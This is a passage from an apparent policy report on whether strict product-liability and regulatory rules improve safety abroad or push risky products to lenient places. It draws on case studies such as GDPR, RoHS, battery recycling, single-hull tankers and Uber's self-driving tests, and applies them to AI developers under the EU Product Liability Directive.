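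If AI developers behave the same way, lawsuits over medical advice might make several of them slower to release health features but have little effect on their coding tools. It is hard to know whether that would be good for users. Patients may have missed out on some useful devices because of the lawsuits, but they may also have avoided some dangerous ones.

### The suppliers who stopped selling implant materials

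In the 1980s, the Texan company Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon, a plastic it bought from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke apart and damaged patients' jawbones. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them. In the early 1990s, DuPont and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

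Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this sudden rise in suppliers' liability risk to study its effect on innovation. They found a large fall in innovation in medical implants, but no significant change in patenting of polymers, the group of materials that includes Teflon. The suppliers' liability therefore reduced innovation mainly further down the supply chain. The study's main limitations are that it covers one unusual episode and measures innovation, not patient safety. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

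The developer of a general-purpose model can be in a similar position to DuPont. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small diet app pays a developer €2,000 a year to use its model, of which €500 is profit. If the developer would have to pay the full damages of €20,000 when a defect in the model injures one of the app's users, it would lose money on average on this customer once the yearly chance of a successful claim was more than 2.5%. Legal fees would lower that threshold.

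The developer could charge more or require the app's maker to carry insurance. It could also refuse to supply health apps, as DuPont refused to supply implant makers. Many careful deployers might then lose access to the model because of the risk from a few careless ones.

But AI developers have more control over the final product than DuPont did. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that developers of general-purpose models may want products built on them to meet certain EU requirements by default. They were writing about regulation, but a developer could do the same to reduce its liability. How well this works depends on how the developer releases the model.

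| | Teflon supplier | Developer that runs the model itself | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make customers' products safer? | Only slightly | Yes, through training and filters | Partly, because customers can remove safeguards |
| Can it see how customers use what it supplies? | Only if they tell it | To a large extent, if it keeps logs | Usually not |
| Can it stop a dangerous use? | It can refuse further sales | It can cut off access | Not once others have copies |

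Most developers would also lose more by leaving the market than DuPont did. Implant materials were a tiny part of DuPont's business, whereas many people want general-purpose models for questions about health, law and money. A developer that stopped supplying health apps could still face claims from users of its own chatbot. The app makers, however, might cope better than the implant makers did, because they can often switch to another model quickly if other developers are still willing to supply them. Implant makers had to test a new material and might need regulators' approval to use it.

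### When liability deters

Liability seems most likely to improve safety when the firm that pays can reduce the risk, victims can trace the harm to that firm, and enough of them make claims. DuPont could do little about the design of Vitek's implants, so it protected itself by leaving the market. A developer that runs its own model can often fix the problem, which will usually cost less than giving up its customers.

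Frequent claims may deter more than occasional large ones. Research on crime has found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and van Rooij and Brownlee recommend studying liability in the same way. They describe a laboratory game by Eisenberg and Engel in which players could claim damages from those who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm sustained cooperation only if claims were sufficiently likely. Tripling the damages also sustained it. By this reasoning, many small awards in France could influence a developer more than a remote chance of a huge one in the United States. But people brought few cases under the EU's 1985 directive, so there may not be many awards in France.

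Liability also has to affect decisions when people make them. For *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon gave about 700 first-year law students descriptions of risky behavior and asked how likely they would be to take part. The students were much less willing when they faced possible criminal penalties, but the threat of paying damages made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about companies, because the students had nothing at stake and no legal department to advise them.

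Studies of individual doctors or students may understate how carefully a large developer responds to liability. Suppose that a developer's chatbot injures 10,000 people a year and only 1% of them claim. The developer still gets 100 claims a year, so it can estimate what they will cost and compare that with the price of a filter. A doctor whose patients claim equally rarely might never be sued and could easily ignore the risk. But because the other 99% of the chatbot's victims never claim, the developer still has too little reason to prevent their injuries.

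Nobody seems to have measured whether liability has made any AI system safer. The effect will probably depend on the type of harm. If someone gets bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's advice, a court can use a blood test and perhaps a chat log to connect the injury to the chatbot. If the same chatbot gave slightly bad diet advice to millions of people, doctors might see more heart disease, but no individual patient could show that the chatbot had caused it. Liability would give the developer a reason to prevent the poisoning but almost none to improve the diet advice, even if the diet advice did far more damage.

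## Evidence that strict rules raise standards elsewhere

French liability law might lead a developer to make its chatbot safer in France, but users in Chicago benefit only if the developer changes the product there too. Most research on such spillovers concerns regulation, and the best-measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018.

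Companies that break the GDPR risk both fines and damages claims. A fine can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, count 833 EU fines by March 2026 for using personal data without a sufficient legal basis. These came to about €3 billion, or €3.6 million each on average. Individual users can usually claim much less, so fines were probably the main reason companies changed their practices. The GDPR is therefore better evidence about the AI Act, which also sets minimum standards backed by fines, than about the PLD.

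### Trackers on websites

Most websites load advertisements, videos, visitor counters or other material from other companies' servers. Many of these third parties can recognize the same person later, often by storing a small file called a cookie in the browser. Under the GDPR, a website that passes on personal data in this way generally needs the visitor's consent, and it can be jointly liable for what the third party does with the data.

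Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They grouped the sites by where the owner and the audience were located. The law applied to every group except non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, which made up about 62% of the sample. The table shows the change in each group immediately after the law took effect.

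| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Third parties contacted | Third parties setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law didn't cover also cut back slightly. They contacted about 15 third parties each, and this number fell by 2.2%, or about one fewer for every three websites. But by November 2018 they were contacting more third parties than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies also returned to its earlier level, and didn't fall again until the autumn, around the time that new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block many tracking cookies.

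It is hard to be sure that the GDPR caused even the small initial fall, because the law could have influenced any website in the world, leaving no untouched group for comparison. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists this among the main difficulties in studying the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues found no significant change at piracy websites, whose owners had little reason to obey a privacy law, so the fall elsewhere seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But some owners outside the EU may have cut back because they weren't sure whether the law covered them, rather than because they chose to run one version of their site worldwide.

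Most of the reduction came from less popular websites. A small site may find it easier to drop a third party than to work out who may legally be tracked. Google, the largest supplier of these tools, gained market share as the market shrank. In tools for analyzing visitors, its share rose by 1.4 percentage points from about 39%. Peukert and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred a large supplier with the resources to survive legal challenges. Small firms that build on AI models might also prefer large suppliers under the PLD, since they can be liable for a defect in a model they did not make. That would make their users safer only if the largest developers also had the safest models.

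Other research has found less sign of a spillover. In its main analysis, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) estimates that the GDPR removed about four trackers per website. A second analysis compared EU users of EU websites with American users of non-EU websites, the group the law was least likely to reach. If spillovers had hidden part of the effect in the main analysis, this comparison should have produced a larger estimate, but it produced a smaller one of about three trackers.

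In the most recent measurements, Yu and colleagues visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries. The sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers on average when visited from Germany or Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, so some European practice has spread. But Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside the EU much more than anyone else.

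Five of the eight other countries, including Brazil and India, also require consent before tracking. Yu and colleagues judge that none of them enforces its law as actively as Germany and Spain do. A strict law that nobody enforces seems to do little even for the country's own residents, and liability law can fail in the same way if victims don't sue.

### Promises to American users

Researchers can also look for spillovers in privacy policies, since nearly every large website publishes one. When the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook changed their policies for users everywhere, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels effect. But Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites without changing the American one.

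Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), checked whether websites gave Americans the same privacy terms as Europeans after the GDPR. Assistants compared the privacy policies of 150 websites popular in the United States, from before and after the GDPR, against nine of its requirements, such as the right to have personal data deleted. By October 2018, 52 of the websites met most of the requirements for their European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. Overall, 58 websites gave Europeans better terms.

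Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to have found the opposite. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75% used the same privacy policy for American and European users. They also found that firms were more likely to extend the protections that cost less to provide, according to an interview in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*.

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. A policy can use the same words for everyone and still give people different rights. Pinterest showed Americans a policy with a list of GDPR rights that began "If you're an EEA user" (the European Economic Area is the EU plus three neighbors). A count of identical policies would include Pinterest as a spillover, although its American users gained nothing from the list, so the 75% figure probably overstates how much protection spread.

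Companies can also easily take back their promises. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 its policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Even a company that makes the same promise everywhere may not keep it. Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on, but according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, the feature was on by default for many Americans.

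The researchers also disagree about why some firms extended protection to Americans. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit the usual explanation, that it is costly for a firm to maintain different standards. Frankenreiter tested this explanation on 70 websites that had strengthened their policies. If it were right, websites with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, and the largest websites less likely, because they can best afford two systems. But the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and the largest websites were *more* likely to treat everyone alike.

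Frankenreiter suspects that firms were trying to win customers' trust or to persuade American politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary. Dating and adult websites, whose users have obvious reasons to worry about privacy, were especially likely to extend the protections. This is suggestive, but 70 websites is a small sample to divide by industry.

The strongest predictor in Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's research was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. In the NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues may persuade the American side of a firm to take the GDPR seriously. But the GDPR covers data that a European office handles even when the user is American, so some of these firms may simply have been obeying the law.

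Competition can also improve terms without any foreign law. *Contracting for Personal Data*, an earlier study of American privacy policies by Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, found that firms did not offer the most exploitative terms they could have, although contract law placed few limits on them. Some of the improvement around 2018 might have happened anyway.

### Why technology spread further than legal rights

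A website that deletes an advertising company's code removes it for visitors everywhere, unless the site adds a way to load the code only in some countries. A privacy policy, however, can limit a legal right to Europeans in one sentence. This difference probably explains most of the gap between Peukert and colleagues' results and Frankenreiter's. Frankenreiter acknowledges that a study of privacy policies would miss changes to the structure of websites.

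The distinction may not last, though. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the most popular websites have since begun to vary the trackers themselves by country. Once a firm has built the tools to do this, it can add further differences cheaply. An AI developer might likewise respond to its first European judgment by making a change for everyone, because that is quickest, and later confine the change to Europe.

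For AI, compensation rights are even easier to confine to one country than filters are. A developer can give Americans the safer chatbot it built for France without offering them anything like the PLD's presumptions of defect or its ban on contract terms that limit liability.

### Cars

The idea that strict standards spread through trade is older than the GDPR. In a 1995 book, the political scientist David Vogel called it the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. He argued that firms which already have to meet a strict standard in one place gain a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. Frankenreiter points out that Vogel did not argue, as people often think, that carmakers built every car to California's standard because two versions would have cost too much.

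For many years, carmakers sold a cleaner model in California and a "49-state" model in the rest of the country. California's standards spread largely through law. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt them, and several northeastern states did so in the 1990s. Carmakers then agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide from the 2001 model year, partly to avoid following different rules in different states.

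Perkins and Neumayer (2012) found that developing countries tended to have stricter car emission standards if they exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards, or if their car industries had more foreign investment. The study measured what governments required, not how clean the cars were. Growing richer may also lead a country both to export more cars and to want cleaner air, and statistical controls can only partly rule out this explanation.

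Siegmann and Anderljung expect something similar for the AI Act. Once companies sell EU-compliant products in a country, that country can adopt similar rules without adding much to the companies' costs.

This works less well for liability. A carmaker whose cars already meet California's standard pays nothing extra when Oregon adopts it, while its rivals may have to redesign their engines. But strict liability makes even a careful firm pay for the accidents that still happen. In the earlier two-country model with a single version, raising the lenient country's payment from $4 million to $16 million would cost the developer about $0.9 million a year, even after it adjusted its spending on care. A developer that already complies with the PLD might therefore support new safety standards in the United States but oppose a strict liability law there. It would back the liability law only if it expected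 its rivals to lose much more.

### Lead in electronics

Electronics are a better example of one standard changing products worldwide. Since July 2006 the EU's RoHS directive has restricted lead and several other hazardous substances in most new electrical equipment. Manufacturers had long used tin-lead solder to join components to circuit boards. The usual replacement melts at about 217°C instead of 183°C, so factories had to change their ovens and check that every component could survive the extra heat.

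Running leaded and lead-free processes side by side was expensive. A factory had to keep two sets of parts and keep leaded solder out of products bound for Europe. Chip makers also often couldn't tell whether a chip would end up in a laptop sold in Europe or the United States. Many large manufacturers therefore moved most of their production to lead-free solder for all markets.

In late 2001 the Dutch authorities held up about 1.3 million PlayStation consoles because cables supplied with them contained too much cadmium, a toxic metal. Sony then introduced limits on hazardous substances for its suppliers around the world. It was responding to a minimum standard and the loss of sales just before Christmas, not to lawsuits over cadmium poisoning.

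The switch away from lead affected even firms that wanted to avoid it. RoHS didn't apply to military and aerospace equipment, and makers of this equipment had good reason to keep using lead, because parts coated with pure tin can grow tiny metal whiskers that cause short circuits. But component makers had switched to lead-free parts for their much larger consumer business, so leaded parts became harder to buy. A rule meant to reduce the danger from hazardous substances had increased the risk of short circuits in equipment it didn't cover.

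The same could happen with AI. If a developer trains its only model to avoid questions about poisons because it could be held liable in Europe, a toxicologist in Chicago gets a less useful model too, though chatbot users in general might still be better off.

RoHS supports a prediction about AI liability only where a developer would find it as awkward to maintain two versions of a model as electronics companies found it to use two kinds of solder. Even then, a developer facing only the PLD could leave its model unchanged and pay damages. Electronics companies didn't have that option under RoHS.

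### Firms that chose one standard

Some firms follow one strict standard everywhere even though no law requires it. Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000) studied American multinationals operating in poorer countries. Those that applied their own strict environmental standard worldwide had much higher stock-market values, relative to their assets, than those that followed local rules.

Firms that adopt a strict worldwide standard may be more valuable for reasons other than the standard itself. A profitable firm can more easily afford one, and good managers may both raise a firm's value and prefer cleaner factories. A firm with modern equipment might meet a strict standard at almost no extra cost, while a struggling rival with old plants could not. Separating these explanations from the effect of the standard would require something that pushed some firms to adopt one for reasons unrelated to their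 performance.

The research weakens the argument that firms must take advantage of lax rules to succeed. It provides little evidence about liability, since the firms chose their standards voluntarily and those standards covered factory pollution, not product safety. If the most valuable AI developers turn out to offer the same safeguards everywhere, this will be weak evidence that the safeguards made them valuable.

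### The spread of the 1985 directive

More than a dozen countries outside the EU, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, adopted rules modeled at least partly on the EU's 1985 directive on product liability. Nobody seems to have shown that the directive also changed products in those countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung found no evidence either way in 2022.

The directive would have been very hard to study, so the missing evidence doesn't mean that it had no effect. Member states implemented it at different times, and France did so only in 1998, a decade late. Courts in several countries already made manufacturers pay in many cases, so the directive changed the written law more than it changed firms' expected liability. Researchers can count the trackers on a website from anywhere in the world, but they have no comparable record of how safe each country's products were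 in 1987.

The directive may also have had little effect to find. With only about 47 known claims a year across the EU, a manufacturer had no strong reason to redesign a product for Europe, let alone for the rest of the world. In 2003, the comparative lawyer Mathias Reimann called the directive's worldwide success a "hollow victory" because many countries had adopted the European model but it mattered little in practice.

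Other countries could still protect their users more by copying the PLD than by waiting for firms to extend European safeguards. In the earlier model with separate versions, copying the strict country's payment would cut the lenient country's risk from 25% to 6.25%. A country that copies the PLD's wording but has slow courts and few lawyers willing to take injury cases would gain much less.

AI companies facing American lawsuits have made some changes for users everywhere, but regulators and the press were also pressing them at the time. The PLD could, in principle, provide a cleaner test. Researchers could put the same dangerous questions to chatbots from inside and outside the EU, before and after 9 December 2026, much as Yu and colleagues visited websites from ten countries. An improvement everywhere would be ambiguous, because developers might be selling a single version or the models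 might just have become better.

The late national laws might help separate these explanations. Germany has passed its law and France has not, so for a while a developer's expected liability may rise more in Germany than in France. If a chatbot became more careful with German users first, ordinary progress in AI would be an unlikely reason. Identical answers in both countries would be harder to interpret, since a developer would probably treat the EU as one market even if it cared a great deal about liability.

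## Evidence that risky products and activities move to lenient places

When one country tightens its rules, a firm may send its riskier products or work to another country instead of making them safer. Most of the well-documented cases followed a change in regulation, such as an emission limit or a ban, so they are weaker evidence about liability.

### Battery recycling after the US lead limit

Recyclers melt down nearly all used car batteries for their lead. The smelting can release lead into the air, which harms the growth of unborn babies and lowers children's IQ. On 12 January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

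In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that lead in the air near US plants that had exceeded the new limit fell by about 44% compared with plants that had already met it. US exports of used batteries to Mexico, flat since 2005, quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Between 2008 and 2013, Mexican battery recyclers' value added (roughly their sales minus the cost of materials) grew by 243%, compared with 62% in the previous five years, while similar Mexican industries shrank slightly.

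Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican plant with mothers living two to four miles away. The share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from about 9.5%. The whole increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly treat poorer families and where the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. Litzow and coauthors later found that children exposed to the plants scored 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations lower on high school exams, according to the Center for Global Development.

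The main weakness of the birthweight study is that nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so Tanaka and colleagues had to infer the plants' effect on birthweight from distance and timing. But they compared mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so a change in hospital care is unlikely to explain the result.

The American limit was probably not the only reason for the move. One estimate put the cost of meeting it at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants combined. Rice (2026), in *Lead Battery Recycling and the Ecologically Unequal Exchange of a Crescive Contaminant*, reports that Clarios alone saves around $30 million a year by recycling in Mexico, so it must be saving on other things too, such as wages. Its predecessor already had a Mexican plant in 2004, before the new limit. Lower costs already favored moving, and the limit may have decided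 the matter.

### Why most industry stays put

Battery recycling seems to be an exception. The World Bank concluded in 2020 that strict environmental rules had not caused large moves to countries with weaker ones. As Tanaka and colleagues note, Hanna (2010) found that US clean-air rules led American multinationals to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries. American factories' emissions of common air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 even though output rose. Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly, so dirty production moving abroad can explain little of it.

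Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) offered one reason why firms rarely move. The industries that spend most on controlling pollution tend to be the hardest to relocate. A cement works, for example, has to stay fairly close to its customers because cement is heavy and cheap. Battery recycling is an exception, because its pollution costs are high but its materials are easy to transport.

An AI model is easier to move than a used battery, but moving it affects liability differently. When a recycler moves to Mexico, its pollution harms Mexican families, who have claims under Mexican law. A developer that moved its servers there would still face the Paris patient's claim under French law. The battery case is therefore a better guide to AI activities that endanger people nearby, such as road tests of self-driving cars, than to chatbots.

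### Single-hull tankers

A single-hull tanker has only one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which barred most single-hull tankers from US waters after 2010, with some exceptions until 2015. The United States acted alone, according to a National Academies Press report, and other countries agreed on a slower phase-out in 1992. The Act also increased shipowners' liability for spills, which gave them reasons to reconsider both who should own the ships and how to build them.

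Europe tightened its rules after two old single-hull tankers, the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, broke up off its coast in 1999 and 2002. Within weeks of the second accident, Spain banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil. *Lloyd's List* reported that the *Almudaina*, a Spanish-operated tanker due to deliver crude oil to Spain, had taken a charter to Philadelphia instead. The article appears in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels* (2006), the record of a January 2003 hearing.

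At the hearing, the shipping executive Robert Cowen testified that very large single-hull tankers at least 25 years old had made 56 voyages to the US Gulf Coast in 2002, over 40% of the world total for such ships hired by the voyage. Only one voyage had gone to the EU, and none to Japan or South Korea. The ships were using an exception that let them unload at a port 18 miles off Louisiana or transfer their oil to other vessels at least 60 miles from shore. The exception had thus drawn the oldest ships to the country with the pioneering law. Cowen's company had spent over $800 million on double-hull tankers and stood to gain from a stricter ban, but his figures were specific enough for others to check.

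*South Korea to ban single-hull tankers by 2011* (Watkins, 2008) reports that single-hull tankers had stopped sailing to European and North American ports by the end of 2007. South Korea had become the leading destination, with 173 of the 628 voyages booked on very large single-hull tankers that year. Such ships carried about 60% of its crude imports by one estimate, though MarineLink (2008) cites a Reuters figure of 43%. The Korean oil industry had lobbied to keep using them until 2015 because double-hull tankers usually cost more to hire.

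On 7 December 2007, a drifting barge struck the *Hebei Spirit*, a single-hull tanker anchored off South Korea's west coast. The barge punched three holes in the ship, which spilled about 10,500 tonnes of oil, the worst spill in the country's history. A second hull might have kept some of the oil in, though nobody can be sure how much. Within about a month, the government had brought its ban on single-hull tankers forward to 2011.

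Some of the trade then moved to other countries. Seatrade Maritime's *Tanker economics seriously tested* (2009) reports that single-hull deliveries to South Korea fell from 182 in 2007 to 27 in roughly the first nine months of 2009. In those months, India received 53, Thailand 46 and Taiwan 33. But deliveries worldwide fell from 699 to 188, so most of the lost Korean trade did not go elsewhere. A slump in shipping had made modern double-hull tankers almost as cheap to hire, so there was little reason to use the old ones. Similarly, AI developers could have less reason to go without safeguards as filters become cheaper to run.

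### An older medicine and less safe cars

People with hemophilia need a protein that helps blood clot. In the early 1980s drug companies made it from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, some of whom had HIV. In late February 1984 Cutter Biological, a unit of Bayer, began selling a version heated to kill the virus. For over a year afterwards it kept selling the unheated version overseas, mainly in Asia and Latin America, according to *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's* (Bogdanich and Koli, 2003), a *New York Times* investigation based on company documents.

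In Hong Kong and Taiwan alone, more than 100 people with hemophilia caught HIV after using Cutter's older medicine. Some may have caught it before the safer version existed, so the number doesn't measure the harm from the delay. Bayer said that some customers doubted the new product, some countries were slow to approve it and a plasma shortage limited supply. Those explanations may be partly true, but the documents showed that the company was also trying to use up its stock of the old product and kept making more for fixed-price contracts. In 1985, US regulators complained that the manufacturers had broken a voluntary agreement to withdraw the old product.

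Companies faced much heavier liability in the United States. Bayer and three other companies paid American patients about $600 million to settle lawsuits over infected clotting products. Patients from Argentina also tried to sue American manufacturers in the US, but in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to send their cases to Argentina. Cutter could not have known in 1984 how those suits would end, and the documents don't show that it chose its markets to avoid lawsuits. But the case shows that Cutter sold two versions of a product when it knew that one was safer.

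Carmakers have sold the same model with different safety equipment in different countries. In 2017 the charity Global NCAP crash-tested an Indian-made Renault Duster without airbags and gave it zero stars out of five for protecting adults. A Duster made in Colombia, with a driver's airbag, had earned four stars in 2015. An Indian Duster with a driver's airbag earned only three in Global NCAP's test, partly because the airbag was smaller than the Latin American one.

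In 2016, testers crashed the cheapest Nissan sedan on sale in Mexico into the cheapest one on sale in the United States. The Mexican car, the Tsuru, had an old design and no airbags, and its driver would probably have died. The driver of the American car, a Versa, would probably have escaped serious injury. Nissan announced shortly before the test that it would stop making the Tsuru in 2017.

Regulation explains much of the difference in airbags. The US has required front airbags in all new cars since 1997, while India did not require a driver's airbag until 2019. American liability law played a smaller part than one might expect. In 2000 the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag, because the suit conflicted with federal standards that had let carmakers introduce airbags gradually.

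Indian law gave carmakers little extra reason to make their cars safer. In 2022 India's Supreme Court upheld an award of 300,000 rupees, then about $4,000, and a replacement car after a Hyundai's front airbags failed to open in a crash. A carmaker selling hundreds of thousands of cars could save far more by leaving an airbag out of each one than it would expect to pay in a few such cases.

### Where medical devices go on sale first

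A company can also expose people in one place to more risk by launching there first. Until 2021, a maker of a new heart valve or artificial hip could often sell it in the EU after a private body certified that it was safe and worked as intended. For high-risk devices, US regulators usually also wanted clinical evidence that patients benefited.

Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010. Regulators issued safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for other differences, the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

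This doesn't prove that companies sent their worst devices to Europe. The EU-first group included 103 devices that the US had not approved, and companies may have launched their most experimental devices in Europe because they could learn from them sooner. Whatever the companies' reasons, European patients got some useful devices earlier but also faced more of the risk from defects that had not yet been found.

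Fear of American lawsuits probably does not explain much of this pattern. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that full federal approval blocks most state-law claims over the safety of the highest-risk devices, so companies that obtained it gained considerable protection from liability.

In May 2021, the EU began applying stricter rules for medical devices, including tougher requirements for clinical evidence. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, about half of manufacturers said they were giving the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices, or planned to. The association wanted looser rules, and the survey measured intentions rather than actual launches. Still, the answers fit the earlier pattern. If companies launch first wherever approval is easiest, tightening the rules can move the early risks to patients in another country and delay the benefits for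 patients at home.

### Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco, with employees ready to take over. California required a permit to test such cars. Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars were more like Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit. The state revoked the registration of 16 cars, and Uber put them on trucks to Arizona, where self-driving cars needed only the same registration as any other vehicle. Twenty other companies were following California's rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016).

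The dispute was over permits, which Arizona did not require for testing, and had little to do with liability. Someone hit by a test car could sue Uber in either state, and Arizona's constitution forbids caps on damages for injury or death. Arizona's law was more lenient in one respect, since it generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. But Uber would normally be responsible for its own test drivers' mistakes.

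The move was also less of an escape than it seemed. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reports that Uber had run a self-driving program in Arizona since 2015, and that Alphabet and General Motors were testing there too. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, found from the car's records that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the system discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing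 away from a crosswalk.

The system detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the employee in the driver's seat to take over. That employee had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down toward a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

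NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also blames Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In autumn 2017 Uber had switched from two employees per car to one, partly to run more cars. After the crash it went back to two and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, later software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

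The NTSB report is strong evidence that Uber's testing was careless, but weaker evidence that the move to Arizona caused the death. Uber was testing in five places, including San Francisco, and one death is too few to compare their safety. The California permit that Uber had refused to seek might not have prevented the death, either. The NTSB recommended that Arizona adopt a stricter permit than California's, with developers submitting a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers and experts reviewing it before the permit is granted.

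Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so Arizona's lenient testing rules didn't free it from liability. Liability didn't prevent the crash, even though Uber could afford to pay and the family could easily show which car was responsible. Settling over one death may have cost Uber little compared with the value of running more test cars.

### Driverless services up to 2026

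Companies still choose where to offer driverless services partly based on the rules. In late 2025, Tesla carried paying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacked permission for a driverless service, it used human drivers with its self-driving software, according to S&P Global (2025).

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026 after a setback in New York (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026). By October, driverless trucks were also running in Texas, some without a backup driver (Mogg, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, 2026).

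But California's stricter permits have not driven the industry away. Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County when the state enlarged its permitted area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Uber took its self-driving cars out of the state in 2016 rather than apply for a test permit. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reports that it now plans to launch a service in the Bay Area with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro, before taking it to Houston in 2027. A large market with many wealthy customers can be worth the trouble of a permit, and many of the industry's engineers are also in California.

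Permits don't necessarily keep fleets small. In August 2026 Nevada's transport authority approved up to 5,000 driverless Teslas in the Las Vegas area for the first year, and up to 1,000 vehicles each for Waymo and Aviari, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

Texas has become less lenient. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licenses and emergency plans, which followed cases of robotaxis blocking first responders. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over a flooding incident in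 Texas. So a problem in a lenient state can lead to a fix for cars elsewhere, at least when a company runs the same software everywhere.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI

In each case, the firm could treat one place differently from another, and most of the direct harm occurred where the risky product or activity went. The victims' ability to claim varied much more from case to case.

| Case | What the firm could vary | How well victims could claim | Who bore the harm |
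|---|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | Where it sent used batteries | Poorly, because proving the cause of a low birthweight is hard | Families near Mexican plants |
| Single-hull tankers | The route | Better, but a treaty capped total compensation | People on the Korean coast |
| Clotting factor | Which version it shipped | Poorly in US courts if they lived abroad | Patients in Asia and Latin America |
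| Cars | The safety equipment | For small sums in India | People in and around the cars |
| Medical devices | Where it launched first | Reasonably well, though European awards were modest | The first patients |
| Self-driving tests | Where it tested | Well | Other road users in Tempe |

A firm may therefore move a risky activity to avoid a permit or a ban, as Uber did, even if people in the new place have strong legal claims against it. But a firm trying to reduce its liability has to move the risk to where claims are weaker, because it saves nothing if the people there can make it pay just as much.

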